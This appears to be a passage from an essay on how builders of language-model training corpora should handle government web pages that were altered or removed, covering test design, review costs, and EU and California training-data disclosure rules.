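The CDC had weak evidence for changing its web page's conclusion about whether vaccines cause autism, and pediatricians' organizations and several state health departments rejected the change. Corpus builders should favor the old text on that question. They should still include the new text, with its date, because a model trained without it would give a wrong answer about the CDC's current position.

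For a time, the gender identity columns were missing from past editions of the Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey. They were probably removed because of the order against promoting "gender ideology", which has no bearing on whether people answered the survey accurately. Only access to the data had changed, so a corpus builder working then should have restored the columns from an archive, with the survey's date and a note that later editions don't include the question.

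### Where the rule gives no clear answer

In the spring of 2013, the FDA had lowered the recommended dose of zolpidem but Canada had not. A corpus builder who required outside agreement would have given the old dose the same weight as the new one for months. The same problem arises whenever an agency corrects a mistake before its peers do. For doses and safety warnings, it's probably better to favor the more cautious version until other regulators have reviewed the evidence.

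Independent bodies disagree about puberty blockers and hormones for minors, so the builder keeps documents from both sides. This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how many documents to keep from each side.

A single edit can also be partly right. When the CDC dropped its range for defensive gun uses in 2022, it removed a doubtful high estimate along with lower ones that had better support. Corpus builders can apply the rule to separate claims, but they can't sensibly apply it to the page as a whole.

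Corpus builders also need independent bodies to consult. Nobody outside the Russian government can check mortality figures that it never published. Even in a democracy, a medical association may have relied on data from the agency being checked, so its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Then there is the amount of work. A Common Crawl snapshot from early 2025 had about 12 million .gov pages. Suppose that 1% of them changed in substance over a year and that each took ten minutes to judge. That would take

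120,000 × 10 minutes = 20,000 hours,

or about ten people working full time. A large company could afford this, but most university teams could not. Models could do a first sort, though the results from Zeng and colleagues suggest that people would need to check the details.

### Checking the corpus and the model

A builder can run the same questions on every new model and see whether the answers change. The design of Phan and Nguyen's test is useful for this because it stores both the old and new answers, varies whether the question has a date, and includes places that the reform didn't change. If a model also gets those places wrong, outdated training data isn't the explanation.

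Small differences between models mean little. With 200 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points,

so a gap of less than about ten points between two models could be chance.

Test answers need dates too, because an outdated answer key can make a successful update look like a failure. Huang and colleagues trained a model on current guidance and tested it on an older test whose lung cancer answers were mostly out of date. The model's score on that part fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, but its score on lung cancer cases with current answers rose from 44.8% to 58.4%.

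Corpus builders can find gaps before training starts by counting documents by agency and year. In a hypothetical case, a 2024 crawl has 10,000 pages from an agency and the filters keep 3,000. If the next year's crawl has 6,000 pages and the filters keep 1,800, the filters kept 30% both times, so the loss happened on the agency's site or in the crawler. If the crawl still has 10,000 pages but the filters keep 1,800, the builder's filters caused the loss. Counts won't reveal silent alteration, because a rewritten page is still one page. To detect it, the builder has to compare the text with an archived copy.

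To find out whether a gap matters, researchers could train pairs of small models that differ only in the archived text. A common estimate of the computation needed is 6 × parameters × tokens. For one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, this gives

6 × 10⁹ × (20 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations,

or about three and a half days on one high-end chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Five pairs would cost around $2,000 at typical rental prices. Repeating the pairs with different random starting points would show how much of a difference is chance. But small models rarely learn facts that appear only a few times, so finding no difference wouldn't prove that a commercial model is unaffected.

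### Would disclosure rules reveal a gap?

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what the summary must include. Providers must name the large public datasets they used. For pages they crawled themselves, they must give the months of collection and list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. They don't have to list individual pages or reveal the exact mix of sources. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply.

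A summary could reveal a very large gap. For example, a company whose own crawl began in February 2025 would have missed the pages that agencies had removed in January and not yet restored. But a company that used Common Crawl can name it as a public dataset without listing its domains. An entry for nih.gov would cover both the research papers in PubMed Central and the agency's health advice, so one could disappear without changing the list. The summary also would not show whether deduplication had kept the old or the new version of a page.

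Compliance started slowly. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that they searched for these summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a Microsoft document that might have been meant as one. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The best summary, for the Swiss model Apertus, scored 93% for transparency, so the form is workable. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

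California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of training datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to the court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). These include the sources, when the developer collected the data and whether collection continues, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI sued, arguing that the law violates its constitutional rights. In March, a judge refused to block the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed. CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, expected the appeals court to rule later in the year, according to its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

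A high-level summary of this kind might list "government websites" and a range of years. The same description would fit a corpus with every version of the CDC's vaccine pages and a corpus with only the newest version.

Developers could fill most of this gap with a table of document counts by agency and year. For the roughly 25,500 .gov domains in one Common Crawl snapshot and 14 years of crawls, it would have

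25,500 × 14 = 357,000

entries, few enough for an ordinary spreadsheet. The European form already has optional boxes where a company could link to one.
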